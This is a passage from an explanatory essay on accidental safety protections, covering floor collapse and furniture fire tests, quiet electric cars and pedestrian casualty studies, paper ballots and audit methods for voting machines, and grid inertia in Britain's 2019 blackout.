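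UL also burned ten simulated basements at a fire training site. *Full-Scale Floor System Field and Laboratory Fire Experiments* (Kerber, Backstrom and colleagues, 2012) reports that solid floors collapsed after an average of 11 minutes 57 seconds, and engineered floors after 7 minutes. These averages are close to the Canadian results, which makes both more believable.

Smoke, heat and carbon monoxide usually endangered residents before the floor failed. In the Canadian test fires with an unprotected floor and an open basement door, smoke blocked the view on the ground floor after about three minutes, and heat or carbon monoxide would have incapacitated a healthy adult there after an average of 3 minutes 36 seconds. The first of these floors failed at 5 minutes 25 seconds. Only one test, with the basement door closed, had a floor fail before conditions would have incapacitated a healthy adult,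 and the difference was 12 seconds.

Firefighters arrive later and wear breathing apparatus, so a floor collapse is a greater danger to them. They may have someone to rescue, because an upstairs bedroom with its door shut stayed survivable throughout the Canadian tests. But they have few ways to tell that a floor is about to fail. They commonly strike it with an axe to feel for softness, yet the deck was still hard when the joists gave way in every new-lumber floor UL tested in 2012. Thermal cameras gave no better warning. Just before the fully loaded I-joist floor collapsed, its top surface was 73°F, while the underside of the deck was 1,195°F.

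Collapses kill and injure firefighters. In reports from January 2005 to March 2011, US government researchers found that 118 structural collapses in residential fires had injured 128 firefighters. It is harder to show that engineered joists made the problem worse. The federal death investigations that Kerber and colleagues list include eight floor collapses with solid lumber and five with engineered joists or trusses. Solid floors were much more common in existing houses, so these counts cannot show which type was more dangerous per fire.

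### Faster fires

Furniture changed over the same decades. Flashover is the moment when a fire in one part of a room spreads to the whole room. Kerber furnished three pairs of living rooms, with modern contents in one room of each pair and older-style contents in the other, and set each sofa on fire with a candle.

The modern rooms reached flashover after 3:40, 4:45 and 3:20. Two of the older-style rooms took 29:30 and 34:15, and the third did not reach flashover. The second pair is the most informative because the rooms differed only in the sofa and chair, which contained polyurethane foam in the modern room and cotton padding in the older one. That difference cut the time to flashover from 34:15 to 4:45.

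Foam releases energy faster than cotton when it burns, though it does not contain much more. In tests from the early 1980s that Kerber cites, a foam chair and a cotton chair each gave off about 420 megajoules. The foam chair peaked at 1,990 kilowatts after 260 seconds, and the cotton chair peaked at 370 kilowatts after 910 seconds. Cotton's slow burning was therefore another accidental protection, at least against open flames. Kerber did not test smouldering cigarettes, which could give a different result.

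Kerber estimates the combined effect by adding the time to flashover to the time a floor lasts in the furnace. American fire crews averaged about 6.4 minutes to reach a house fire, and he allows two more minutes for someone to notice the fire and call. The table applies his method to the first pair of rooms and UL's lightly loaded floors, for a fire directly below an unprotected floor.

| Furnishings | Floor | Collapse after ignition (minutes) | Time left after firefighters arrive (minutes) |
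|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Solid | 48 | 40 |
| Older | I-joist | 36 | 28 |
| Modern | Solid | 22 | 14 |
| Modern | I-joist | 10 | 2 |

On these figures, firefighters lost about 38 minutes, and furniture accounts for roughly two thirds of that. Going back to solid joists would recover only 12 or 13 minutes.

The timber industry rejects this use of furnace times. The American Wood Council's *Basis of IRC Membrane Protection Provisions* calls it "misleading and ill-advised", because the fuel, the air supply and the time of ignition all vary, and argues that floors would probably last much longer in real fires. Those conditions do vary, so the table is useful only for comparing the four combinations. But the Canadian tests are evidence against the claim that floors would last much longer. Their solid floor lasted 12:20 from ignition, less than UL's did in the furnace, although the researchers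 had deliberately chosen a severe fire.

### The 2012 rule and its exemption

The International Residential Code is a model code that American states and cities can adopt and amend. Its 2012 edition added a rule that builders must cover the underside of house floors that did not already need a fire rating. They can use half-inch gypsum board, a 5/8-inch wood panel or an equivalent material. The rule does not apply above a space with sprinklers, or above a crawl space not intended for storage or fuel-burning appliances. Builders may also leave up to 80 square feet per storey uncovered.

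Another exemption covers floors with solid joists 2-by-10 or larger, and any other floor shown to perform as well in a fire. The fire service had asked for protection against collapse but reported few problems with solid joists over many decades, so the committee accepted their fire performance as the minimum, although it was a by-product that nobody had specified.

To use it, regulators needed a number. They took 15.5 minutes, which is how long a 2-by-10 lasts at half its design load according to the timber industry's standard calculation. The method reduces the joist by the depth of wood that fire has charred or weakened, about 0.6 inches after 15.5 minutes. Fire reaches both sides and the bottom, which leaves a core about 0.3 inches wide and 8.5 inches deep. Bending strength varies with width times depth squared, so the fraction left is

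(0.3 × 8.5²) ÷ (1.5 × 9.1²) ≈ 0.175.

Ordinary design strengths include a safety margin, which the method removes by multiplying by 2.85:

0.175 × 2.85 ≈ 0.50.

The joist can then carry only half its design load. To get the exemption for an engineered joist, a manufacturer must show that the joist survives at least 15 minutes 30 seconds in the standard furnace at half load.

The choice of load makes a large difference, since solid joists failed in about seven minutes at full load. The American Wood Council defends half load as realistic because surveys find that most home floors carry less. The Canadian researchers made a similar assumption. This is reasonable for an ordinary room, but a floor under heavy storage would fail sooner.

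The more serious objection is that the benchmark may be too low. Kerber and colleagues warn that unprotected solid joists also collapse while firefighters may still be working above them. They argue that even the 18-minute result leaves little or no safety margin, and they recommend protecting solid joists too. In their tests, gypsum board delayed the collapse of a solid floor by about 26 minutes. The floor rule was based on what an old product happened to achieve, whereas the rule for gas odorant was based on the concentration at which gas can explode.

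That product may also have changed. UL took 2-by-8 joists from a house built around 1940 and loaded them to their design limit. They lasted 18 minutes 5 seconds, compared with 7 minutes 4 seconds for the new 2-by-10s. Kerber and colleagues suspect the wood explains the difference, since the old joists were denser and drier. Bwalya and colleagues attribute it to load, because the deeper new joists carried much more weight. One test of each is not enough to separate the two explanations.

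The exception for uncovered areas also reduces fire protection. A truss floor that used it lasted 13.1 minutes, about twice as long as a similar floor with no protection but less than any fully covered floor in the table above. In UL's tests of spray coatings, a fire-retardant coating kept an I-joist floor up for only 8 minutes 40 seconds. A thicker coating that swells when heated kept the floor up for 17 minutes 50 seconds, but it cost too much to compete with gypsum board, and its makers had not designed it for wood.

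Eight states had enacted the requirement, some with changes, when the American Wood Council wrote its paper some time after the 2015 edition of the code. Canada's 2020 national code still did not require a ceiling under house floors. Canadian research found that smoke usually overcomes residents first, which helps explain why a code concerned mainly with residents might leave floors bare, but that research did not consider firefighters.

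### Engine noise

A petrol engine makes noise because it burns fuel in rapid small explosions, and car makers have spent decades trying to muffle it. The remaining noise was a useful warning to pedestrians. Someone stepping out between parked cars could hear an approaching car, and blind people relied on the sound to judge when to cross.

Electric motors are much quieter than combustion engines, and hybrids often run on their electric motors at low speed. The difference in noise mostly disappears as a car speeds up. Above about 30 km/h the tyres make more noise than the engine, according to *New Risk Situations Related to Low Noise from Electric Vehicles*. The danger from quiet cars should therefore be greatest in car parks, at junctions and on slow city streets.

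Regulators responded by requiring artificial sound. The United States requires it below 30 km/h, according to Monash Lens' *The silent risks of electric vehicles* (2019). A United Nations regulation adopted in 2017 for cars sold in Europe and elsewhere requires it only up to 20 km/h. An electric car in Europe may therefore have neither engine noise nor artificial sound between 20 and 30 km/h, when its tyres are still fairly quiet. The European Union, which then included Britain, made artificial sound compulsory on new models from July 2019. Australia followed for new electric cars in November 2025, according to The Driven.

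### Two British studies that seem to disagree

Two studies used the same police records of British road casualties and reached different conclusions. Edwards, Moore and Higgins (2024), in *Pedestrian safety on the road to net zero*, found that electric and hybrid cars hit pedestrians at about twice the rate of petrol and diesel cars. Wadud (2025), in *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles*, found no difference between fully electric and conventional cars.

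Edwards and colleagues report casualties per 100 million miles, and Wadud reports them per billion. Multiplying the first study's rates by ten puts both on the same scale, so 5.16 becomes 51.6 and 2.40 becomes 24.0.

| Pedestrian casualties per billion miles | Electric | Hybrid | Petrol and diesel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and colleagues, 2013–2017 | 51.6 (electric and hybrid together) | – | 24.0 |
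| Wadud, 2014–2018 | 137.2 | 201.6 | 73.6 |
| Wadud, 2019–2023 | 57.8 | 120.1 | 58.9 |

The strangest difference is in the last column, where Wadud's rate for conventional cars is three times that of Edwards and colleagues, even though the two studies overlap for four years. Most of the gap seems to come from the mileage figures. Edwards and colleagues attribute about 3 trillion miles over five years to petrol and diesel cars, or 600 billion a year. The University of Leeds' *EVs 'just as safe for pedestrians'*, a press release on Wadud's study, puts all British car travel at around 250 billion miles a year.

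Missing data explain much of the rest. The records did not give the engine type for 24 percent of the casualties in the first study. Edwards and colleagues left these out, while Wadud shared them among the types in proportion. Doing the same with the first study's data gives about 94,000 casualties from conventional cars. Over five years at 250 billion miles a year, the rate is

94,000 ÷ 1,250 ≈ 75 per billion miles,

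which is close to Wadud's 73.6. The first study's absolute rates are therefore probably too low. Its comparison between types could still be roughly right if it overstated the mileage of both, and Wadud's early figures also show electric and hybrid cars doing worse than conventional ones.

The two studies also measured different cars. In 2017 Britain had about ten hybrids for every fully electric car, so the first study's combined figure mainly reflects hybrids. Taxi and private hire drivers favour hybrids and drive three or four times as far as the average motorist, mostly in cities. Wadud assumed that hybrids cover the same distance as other cars, so he probably overstated their casualty rate. If hybrids covered twice that distance, their rate would fall from 120 to 60, about the same as for the other two types.

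Edwards and colleagues found the extra risk only in towns. Electric and hybrid cars had 2.69 times the casualty rate of conventional cars there, compared with 0.91 times in the countryside. In their summary they give the figure for towns as three times, but that number, 2.97, is the urban ratio divided by the rural one. They suggest that background noise in towns drowns out a quiet car. Taxis working in busy city centres would produce the same pattern, and the study's data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. When the researchers assumed that every car of unknown type was petrol or diesel, the overall ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.63.

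### Did the added sound work?

Neither study shows that it did. The first study's data end in 2017, before the British requirement began, so they can at most suggest that quiet cars were a problem.

Wadud compares casualty rates before and after the rule. They fell by 58 percent for electric cars, 40 percent for hybrids and 20 percent for conventional cars. If electric cars had improved only as much as conventional ones, their rate would have fallen to about 110 per billion miles rather than 57.8. He writes that the rule "likely contributed" but that the data do not support a firm conclusion.

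The timing is another reason for caution. The rate for electric cars fell from 132 in 2018 to 84 in 2019, but the rule covered only new models and only half of that year. Very few cars can have had the device by then, so something else must have caused most of the drop. The rate had also varied widely before the rule, from 329 in 2014 to 121 in 2016, because there were so few electric cars. Newer electric cars are also more likely to brake automatically for a pedestrian, which would reduce casualties with or without a sound.

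Equal casualty rates do not prove that silence is harmless, either. Automatic braking may be offsetting the effect of the missing engine noise, and Wadud accepts that his comparison does not separate the two effects. Casualty figures also would not show whether some blind people had stopped walking along streets they could no longer judge by ear.

Wadud suggests comparing casualties by speed. If the sound works, low-speed casualties should fall more for electric cars than for conventional ones. CarExpert's *EVs, hybrids more likely to hit pedestrians with a key catch* reports that Edwards wants the government to consider fitting the devices to cars that predate the rule. If the government did so in stages, researchers could also compare similar cars with and without the sound over the same months.

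## Paper ballots and voting machines, 2000 to 2026

Voters mark paper ballots because it is a simple way to choose in secret. Because the ballots still exist after the count, they can also settle disputes by letting people who distrust the first result check it. No fault in a counting machine can change the marks, so the ballots are an independent record.

Like the bookkeeper's audit trail, this protection was only partly accidental. Recount laws relied on it, and officials stored ballots on purpose. But it was a by-product of the voting method, and some places had given it up long before computers. The mechanical lever machines that many Americans used in the twentieth century advanced a counter for each vote and kept no individual ballots.

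### From punched cards to touchscreens

In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Many counties used punched cards, and officials argued over holes that voters had only partly punched. The Supreme Court stopped the recount, but the cards still existed, and researchers examined them the following year.

Congress responded with the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which gave states money for new equipment. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) says that officials spent it quickly, typically on electronic systems. Many bought direct-recording machines, on which voters touch a screen and a computer stores their choices in memory. The case for these machines went beyond saving money, because they did away with half-punched holes and some let blind voters vote by listening to an audio ballot.

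The act required a paper record that officials could audit by hand, but a machine could comply by printing its stored votes after the polls closed. Such a printout only repeats what the software stored. Only the voters knew what they had chosen, and they had already left, so they could not check the printout for errors.

### Sarasota County, 2006

In November 2006 Vern Buchanan, a Republican, beat Christine Jennings, a Democrat, by 369 votes in Florida's 13th congressional district. In Sarasota County, 18,412 of 142,532 ballots (12.9 percent) recorded no vote in the race, compared with 2.1 to 5.9 percent in the district's other four counties.

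Sarasota voters used touchscreens at the polls and paper for absentee ballots. Election Updates, a blog at the California Institute of Technology, reported that 17.6 percent of early touchscreen ballots had no vote for the House seat, compared with 2.5 percent of absentee ballots. In the governor's race, the figures were 1.4 and 0.7 percent.

If the whole county had matched the absentee rate, about 3,600 ballots would have been blank in the House race, or roughly 14,800 fewer. Jennings led by 5.5 percentage points among Sarasota's recorded votes. If the missing voters had the same preferences, she would have gained about

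14,800 × 0.055 ≈ 810 votes,

more than twice Buchanan's margin. Absentee voters may differ from other voters, so this is only a rough estimate, but it explains why the blank ballots mattered.

The close result triggered a mandatory recount. Officials queried the same machines again, and nothing changed, according to *Florida 2006*, an article on the American Statistical Association's website. The recount was circular because it relied on the machines to check their own results, just as the convictions of subpostmasters relied on Horizon's own figures.

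The House of Representatives then asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to test the machines. Barkakati (2008), in *Results of GAO's Testing of Voting Systems Used in Sarasota County*, reported that the software on 115 machines randomly sampled from 1,499 matched the certified version. GAO also tested 112 ways of casting a vote and deliberately miscalibrated two touchscreens. The machines recorded every test ballot correctly.

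Barkakati told Congress that these tests had greatly reduced the possibility of a machine fault but could not give absolute assurance, because nobody could recreate the conditions of the election. Some voters may have skipped the race on purpose, and others may have missed it because it shared a screen with the governor's race. Jennings was still contesting the result in 2008, but Buchanan kept the seat.

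A paper trail could have shown whether the machines had lost votes, provided that voters had checked their printouts. It would not have revealed the preferences of any voters who had overlooked the race. Hand-marked ballots might have prevented much of the problem, judging by the absentee rate.

### Software independence

In the year of the Sarasota election, Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed a test for voting equipment in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*. A system is software-independent if an undetected error or alteration in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. The software may still contain errors, as long as a wrong result leaves evidence outside the software.

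A paperless touchscreen is not software-independent, because if it stores a vote for the wrong candidate, every later total will contain the same error. Adding a paper record that the voter can check makes it software-independent. If the law also accepts the paper as the official ballot, the system is *strongly* software-independent, because officials can correct the result without holding the election again. Rivest and Wack cite a case in which officials expected paperless equipment to hold 10,000 votes, but it could hold only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election.

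Some officials preferred parallel testing, in which staff cast scripted votes on a few machines during the election. Rivest and Wack object that this may reveal a fault without showing whether it changed the result. Parallel testing might also have missed the storage limit, since a short test would not have filled the memory.

Voluntary federal guidelines adopted the principle of software independence in February 2021 and extended it to hardware faults, according to *A Declaration of Software Independence* (2023). Like the gas odorant rule, the principle leaves the method open, so cryptographic systems can qualify. But compliance is harder to test than whether people can smell gas. *A Declaration of Software Independence* asks, for example, what would rule out a system that raises an alarm at every election, even when the results are correct.

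The definition also does not specify what evidence people should trust instead of the software. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) points out that even a paper system cannot provide convincing evidence if officials do not keep the paper complete and intact.

### How paper returned

States began requiring paper records, and 37 of the 50 had done so by 2019. At first, many counties attached printers to their touchscreens. These printers often used fragile paper rolls that were hard to read and kept votes in the order people cast them, which threatened secrecy. As the machines wore out, many places returned to ballots that voters mark by hand and a scanner counts. Others bought ballot-marking devices, which are touchscreen machines that print a paper ballot and store no votes.

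In 2016 direct-recording machines were still the voting method for about 29 percent of registered voters, and most of those machines had no printer, according to figures from the monitoring group Verified Voting that Declare News' *What Is Meant by the Term ‘Paper Ballots’* cites. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026), published before that year's midterm elections, gives these shares for 2026:

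| Voting method | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Hand-marked paper ballots | 69 |
| Ballot-marking devices | 27 |
| Paperless machines | 4 |

About 96 percent of voters would therefore have a paper record that they could check.

### Auditing a sample of ballots

Counting every ballot by hand is slow and usually unnecessary. In a risk-limiting audit, officials count a random sample by hand and keep adding ballots until there is strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never find that evidence, they count every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full count when the reported winner actually lost.

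Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe a method simple enough for observers to check with pencil and paper. In a two-candidate race with reported margin m, a slightly simplified version works like this:

1. Start with a score T = 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random. Multiply T by 1 + m if it is for the reported winner, or by 1 − m if it is for the loser.
3. Stop when T reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a limit of 5 percent. Otherwise draw again, or count all the ballots.

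T measures how much more likely the sample is under the reported result than under a tie. If the reported winner did not win, T has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

If the reported margin is correct, the logarithm of T grows by an average of about m²/2 per ballot. It has to reach ln(1/risk), so the average sample is roughly

n ≈ 2 ln(1/risk) ÷ m².

At 5 percent risk, ln(20) is about 3. For a margin of 10 percent,

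2 × 3 ÷ 0.10² = 600 ballots,

and for a margin of 2 percent,

2 × 3 ÷ 0.02² = 15,000 ballots.

A margin one fifth as large needs 25 times as many ballots. These figures are averages. Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) found in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* that an initial sample of this size is enough only a little more than half the time. They suggest sampling two to four times as many ballots for a 90 percent chance of finishing without a second round.

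The sample needed to confirm the result of a large election depends on the margin and hardly at all on the number of votes cast. Lindeman and Stark calculate that a sample of roughly 97 ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California at a 10 percent risk limit, although Californians cast 13.7 million. Buchanan's margin was only about 0.15 percent, for which the same formula gives some 2.5 million draws, nearly ten times the number of ballots cast. Officials would have had to count every ballot, but there were no paper ballots to count.

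A comparison audit, in which auditors check individual ballots against the machine's reading of each one, requires far fewer ballots. With a 2 percent margin and 10 percent risk, Lindeman and Stark's rule requires 240 ballots if the auditors find no discrepancies, while the sampling formula above gives about 11,500. But the equipment must report how it read every ballot, and officials must be able to find each one.

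As of June 2026, 16 states conducted risk-limiting audits, according to the Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits*. The Institute for Responsive Government counts 49 states with some kind of post-election audit, but their methods vary, and the federal Election Assistance Commission's *Election Audits Across the United States* (2025) notes that there is no national standard.

All these audits depend on an accurate paper record. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit may be "mere theater" if officials cannot show that nobody has added, altered or lost ballots. An audit also cannot detect that a marking device printed the wrong name, because the count will match the paper.

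### Do voters check the printout?

Only the voter can catch a wrong name. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) tested how often voters do. The researchers set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and recruited 241 people to try "a new type of voting machine". The ballot had 13 races from the city's 2018 election.

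The researchers bought real touchscreen machines on eBay and altered their software so that the final screen showed each person's choices correctly but the printed ballot always had one race wrong. An observer noted who looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and staff recorded who reported a problem. Some participants received prompts or a list of candidates to vote for.

| What the researchers did | People | Looked at the printout (%) | Reported the error to staff (%) |
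|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 | 40 | 7 |
| Put up a sign by the scanner | 30 | 13 | 7 |
| Gave a reminder before voting | 30 | 47 | 7 |
| Said after printing that the paper was the official record | 25 | 92 | 16 |
| Asked after printing whether the voter had reviewed each choice | 31 | 39 | 13 |
| Gave a list, and said the paper was the official record | 13 | 100 | 38 |
| Gave a list, and asked whether the voter had reviewed each choice | 21 | 95 | 86 |

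A readable record protects only if somebody reads it carefully. Of the 25 people who were told that the paper was official, almost all looked at it but only four reported the error. People did far better when they had a list to compare it against, but the researchers had picked the candidates on that list at random, and voters might check less carefully against a list of their own favourites. Several people who noticed the error assumed that they had made it themselves.

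Bernhard and colleagues also worked out how many complaints a dishonest machine would cause. Each altered vote takes one from one candidate and gives one to the other, so reversing a margin m requires changing a fraction m/2 of the ballots. If voters catch and correct a fraction d of the altered ballots, the attacker has to alter more to compensate. A polling place with N voters would then see about

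N × (m/2) × d ÷ (1 − d)

complaints. With 1,000 voters and a 1 percent margin, an 80 percent detection rate would produce 20 complaints, which might prompt an investigation. At 20 percent there would be 1.25. At the 6.6 percent that the experiment found without prompts, there would be about 0.35, or one complaint for every three polling places.

It was a mock election, and people may care more when their vote counts. But when Richard DeMillo, Robert Kadel and Marilyn Marks observed voters in a real polling place, half did not inspect their printouts, and the rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds at a ballot with 18 contests, according to Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*.

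Voters seem to miss changes on their printed ballots more from inattention than from inability. In Kortum and colleagues' 2020 Houston experiment, only 25 of 108 people examined their altered printouts, but 19 of those 25 found a change. Instructions raised the share who looked from 2 to 44 percent. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, Byrne and colleagues, 2022), everyone was required to check against a list, and participants made only four errors in 1,440 contests. Polling places can encourage checking but would find it hard to enforce that level of care on millions of people.

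### Codes that voters cannot read

Some ballot-marking devices print the voter's choices both as text and as a barcode or QR code, and the scanner counts the code. Voters can't read the code, so they can check every name on the ballot and still not know what the scanner will count. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2022) lists an "inconsistent barcode attack", in which the code does not match the text, among the ways these devices can fail.

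This fault is easier to catch than a wrong name, because an audit that reads the text by hand can reveal it. Georgia, which uses the codes statewide, conducts such audits. After the May 2026 primary, officials rolled ten-sided dice to choose batches of ballots for hand-counting across all 159 counties, according to Governing. In 2020 the state's audit became a full hand count of the presidential race and confirmed the result. The codes still make the count depend on an audit that ordinary voters cannot do themselves. Removing the codes would not stop a device from printing the wrong name.

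The dispute is also political. Donald Trump and his allies have attacked Georgia's touchscreen system for six years (Groves, 2026, *Georgia lawmakers punt fight over voting machines to 2028*). In 2024 the state passed a law banning QR codes from the official count after 1 July 2026, but legislators then failed to agree on a replacement. Some voting rights activists wanted a delay because a rushed change could confuse voters (Thanawala and Brumback, 2026, *Georgia’s QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms*). In a special session in June, legislators extended the use of the codes until January 2028 (Dukes, 2026, *Georgia election bill deadlines*).

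The argument continued. Less than two weeks before early voting began in October, the director of the State Election Board asked the Trump administration to examine the machines and prohibit counting by QR code, according to *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines* (Groves, 2026).

### The case for machines

Marking ballots by hand avoids having a machine print the wrong name or a code that voters can't read, but not everyone can do it. A voter who is blind or cannot hold a pen may need another person's help and so lose the secrecy of the vote. A machine can read the choices aloud, enlarge the text or switch languages. It can also produce the right ballot for any precinct, which helps counties where people may vote at any polling place. People marking ballots by hand also make mistakes that can invalidate their votes.

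In 2006, advocates for blind voters argued that printed paper trails were discriminatory and unlawful (Saltman, *Independent Verification*, 2006). Rivest and Wack accepted that a system could be software-independent for most voters but not for a blind voter who needs software to read the printout.

One compromise is to offer marking devices to anyone who wants them while most people mark ballots by hand. Maryland does this, and 1.8 percent of its voters used the devices. When fewer ballots are marked by device, an attacker has to alter a much larger share of them to change the result. Suppose the margin is 0.5 percent and officials will investigate if 1 percent of device users complain. Bernhard and colleagues calculated that voters would have to catch 80 percent of altered ballots if everyone used the devices, but only 6.7 percent in Maryland. If device users make up less than half the margin,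 altering their ballots cannot change the result.

The voters who still use the devices may be the least able to check them, and an attacker could target those who use audio or large text. Bernhard and colleagues suggest a separate offline reader that speaks the printed ballot aloud. A blind voter would still have to trust software, but a marking device that printed the wrong votes could mislead that voter only if the reader was faulty too.

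## Spinning generators and powered telephone lines, 2010s to 2026

As a side effect of their weight, the spinning generators in coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric power stations slow the fall in grid frequency when another station fails. Copper telephone lines also had a useful side effect, because they carried current from the exchange and a phone kept working when the house lost power. Companies are now replacing both technologies for good reasons, and regulators knew in advance that these benefits would be lost.

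### How spinning mass protects a grid

European grids run at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles of current a second, and conventional generators turn in step with the current. If a station fails, the others are suddenly supplying more power than their turbines put in. The difference comes automatically from the energy stored in their rotation, which engineers call inertia, so the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, describes inertia in its *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) as a response that large rotating machines provide inherently.

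The energy in a spinning mass varies with the square of its speed, so a 1 percent fall in frequency releases about 2 percent of the energy. That is where the 2 in the formula comes from:

initial rate of change = (lost power × nominal frequency) ÷ (2 × stored energy).

Suppose a grid loses 1,000 megawatts (MW) and has 200,000 MW-seconds stored in its machines. The frequency starts to fall at

1,000 × 50 ÷ (2 × 200,000) = 0.125 Hz per second.

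With half the stored energy, it falls twice as fast:

1,000 × 50 ÷ (2 × 100,000) = 0.25 Hz per second.

In Britain the frequency should stay above 49.5 Hz after an ordinary failure. It would fall to that limit in four seconds at the first rate and in two seconds at the second. Inertia gives reserves time to start, though it cannot replace the lost station. In 2019 some reserves had up to ten seconds to reach full output, while contracted batteries had to begin within half a second.

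Solar panels have no moving parts. They produce direct current, which an electronic device called an inverter converts to alternating current for the grid. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that wind turbines have heavy rotors, but most connect through similar electronics so that they can turn at whatever speed suits the wind. A fall in grid frequency therefore does not slow the rotor or draw on its energy. Engineers can program inverters to respond to changes in frequency, but someone has to request this feature.

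Motors in factories and elsewhere also add inertia, but the grid operator cannot measure how much. *An Analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB Transmission System Frequency Incident* (MacIver, Bell and Nedd, 2021) cites a long-standing rule of thumb of 1.83 MW-seconds per megawatt of demand on the transmission system. With demand at 29,000 MW, that is about 53,000 MW-seconds, roughly a quarter of Britain's total inertia on the day of the incident.

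### The British blackout of 9 August 2019

At 4:52 on a Friday afternoon, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protective equipment cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second, as it had after other strikes that day. This time, two large power stations and many small generators also stopped supplying power.

| Time after the strike | What happened | Power lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|
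| Almost at once | Small generators disconnected because of a shift in the voltage wave | About 150 |
| Under half a second | Hornsea offshore wind farm cut its output | 737 |
| About 1 second | Steam turbine at Little Barford gas station stopped | 244 |
| 1–2 seconds | Small generators disconnected because frequency was changing too fast | 350–430 |
| 58 seconds | First gas turbine at Little Barford stopped | 210 |
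| Shortly afterwards | More small generators disconnected as frequency reached 49 Hz | About 200 |
| 76 seconds | Automatic equipment began cutting off customers at 48.8 Hz | – |

The small generators had relays meant to detect when their part of the network had become isolated from the main grid, because a generator that keeps running there can be dangerous. Many relays used a rapid change in frequency as the sign of isolation, and the most sensitive ones acted at 0.125 Hz per second, the same rate as in the first calculation above. This setting was safe only while the grid had enough inertia to keep the frequency from changing that fast during ordinary failures.

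The first three losses add up to 1,131 MW. National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), by the company that then operated the system, covers these losses in detail, and its estimate of the stored energy was about 220,000 MW-seconds. The formula gives

1,131 × 50 ÷ (2 × 220,000) ≈ 0.129 Hz per second,

just over the relay setting. Without the 150 MW that small generators lost at the start, it gives 0.111, just under. The formula treats the whole grid as one machine and the losses as simultaneous, so such a narrow difference proves little by itself. But MacIver and colleagues built a detailed simulation that closely matched the recorded frequency, and it supports the same conclusion. Without the first 150 MW, the frequency would probably have stayed above 49.5 Hz.

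Instead, 1.15 million customers lost power. All had it back within 45 minutes, but the rail disruption lasted longer. The control systems of 29 trains shut down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, and 22 of those trains needed a technician to restart them. The emergency disconnection was also less effective than planned. Network companies cut off about 900 MW of demand, but this also disconnected small generators on some of the same local lines, so the grid gained only about 350 MW.

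Inertia was within its normal range that afternoon, so it can't be blamed for all of this. The two large stations should have kept running, and their owners each paid £4.5 million into a fund for consumers. Companies under contract to supply reserves delivered about 1,080 of the promised 1,340 MW, by MacIver and colleagues' estimate. In the simulation, full delivery would have kept everyone connected. The blackout is better evidence that a safety device had come to depend on the grid's inertia than that low inertia was to blame.

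### Changing the relays

Engineers already knew about that dependence. From August 2014 new generating sites of 5 MW or more had to use a less sensitive setting, according to the Energy Networks Association's *Accelerated loss of mains protection change programme stakeholder event*. The programme extended the change to smaller and older sites. Their relays now generally have to tolerate 1 Hz per second and wait half a second before acting. To stay below that rate after losing 1,000 MW, a grid needs only

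1,000 × 50 ÷ (2 × 1) = 25,000 MW-seconds,

an eighth of the earlier figure. In practice it needs more, because the reserves still have to act in time.

Keeping the old relays was expensive. The operator had to limit the output of the largest stations or pay conventional ones to run for their inertia, which cost more than £100 million in 2018. The trade magazine Utility Week later put the annual cost at £150 million to £200 million. Changing the settings was much cheaper. Electricity North West's *ALoMCP window five report* says that a fast-track scheme for the most sensitive relays had approved 49 sites at an extra cost of £245,000, or £5,000 each.

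The savings took time because the operator still had to plan around the remaining sensitive relays. Owners of generators of 11 kW to 50 MW connected before February 2018 had until 1 September 2022 to comply. SP Energy Networks' *Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme* warns that owners who have not complied may face enforcement action.

### Buying inertia

Britain now pays for inertia separately. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which took over from National Grid ESO in 2024, runs two markets for it. According to NESO's *Stability Services from Distributed Assets*, the operator pays for new equipment through a long-term market and buys mainly inertia through a mid-term one.

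Much of the new equipment consists of synchronous condensers, which are essentially generators without turbines. They draw a little power from the grid to keep spinning, and they can support voltage as well as frequency. Some owners add a flywheel to make them heavier. The operator's first stability contracts, in January 2020, were worth £328 million over six years and provided 12,500 MW-seconds. That is about £4.4 million a year per 1,000 MW-seconds, although the price included voltage support. Frontier Economics' *Evolution of the GB inertia market* also cites a later investment of £323 million in Scotland.

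The operator has meanwhile lowered its minimum inertia requirement from 140,000 to 120,000 MW-seconds, and in 2025 NESO proposed 102,000. At that level, losing 1,000 MW would make the frequency fall at about 0.245 Hz per second. That rate would have tripped the old relays, but it is well below the threshold of the new ones. A column in KeyFacts Energy objects that the claimed saving of up to £96 million is too small to justify the risk when balancing the system cost £2.7 billion in 2024/25.

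Whether the lower minimum is safe depends mostly on fast reserves, and some evidence suggests they work. NESO's *Ensuring secure and affordable clean power by 2030 and beyond* reports that its fast service, Dynamic Containment, limited the effect of three simultaneous faults at one power station in 2025. But the substitutes have not completely replaced the stability that spinning generators provided as a by-product. On 22 April 2026, low-carbon sources, including biomass, supplied a record 98.8 percent of Britain's electricity for half an hour, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). The operator was still keeping some conventional stations, usually gas-fired, running at all times for stability.

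### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

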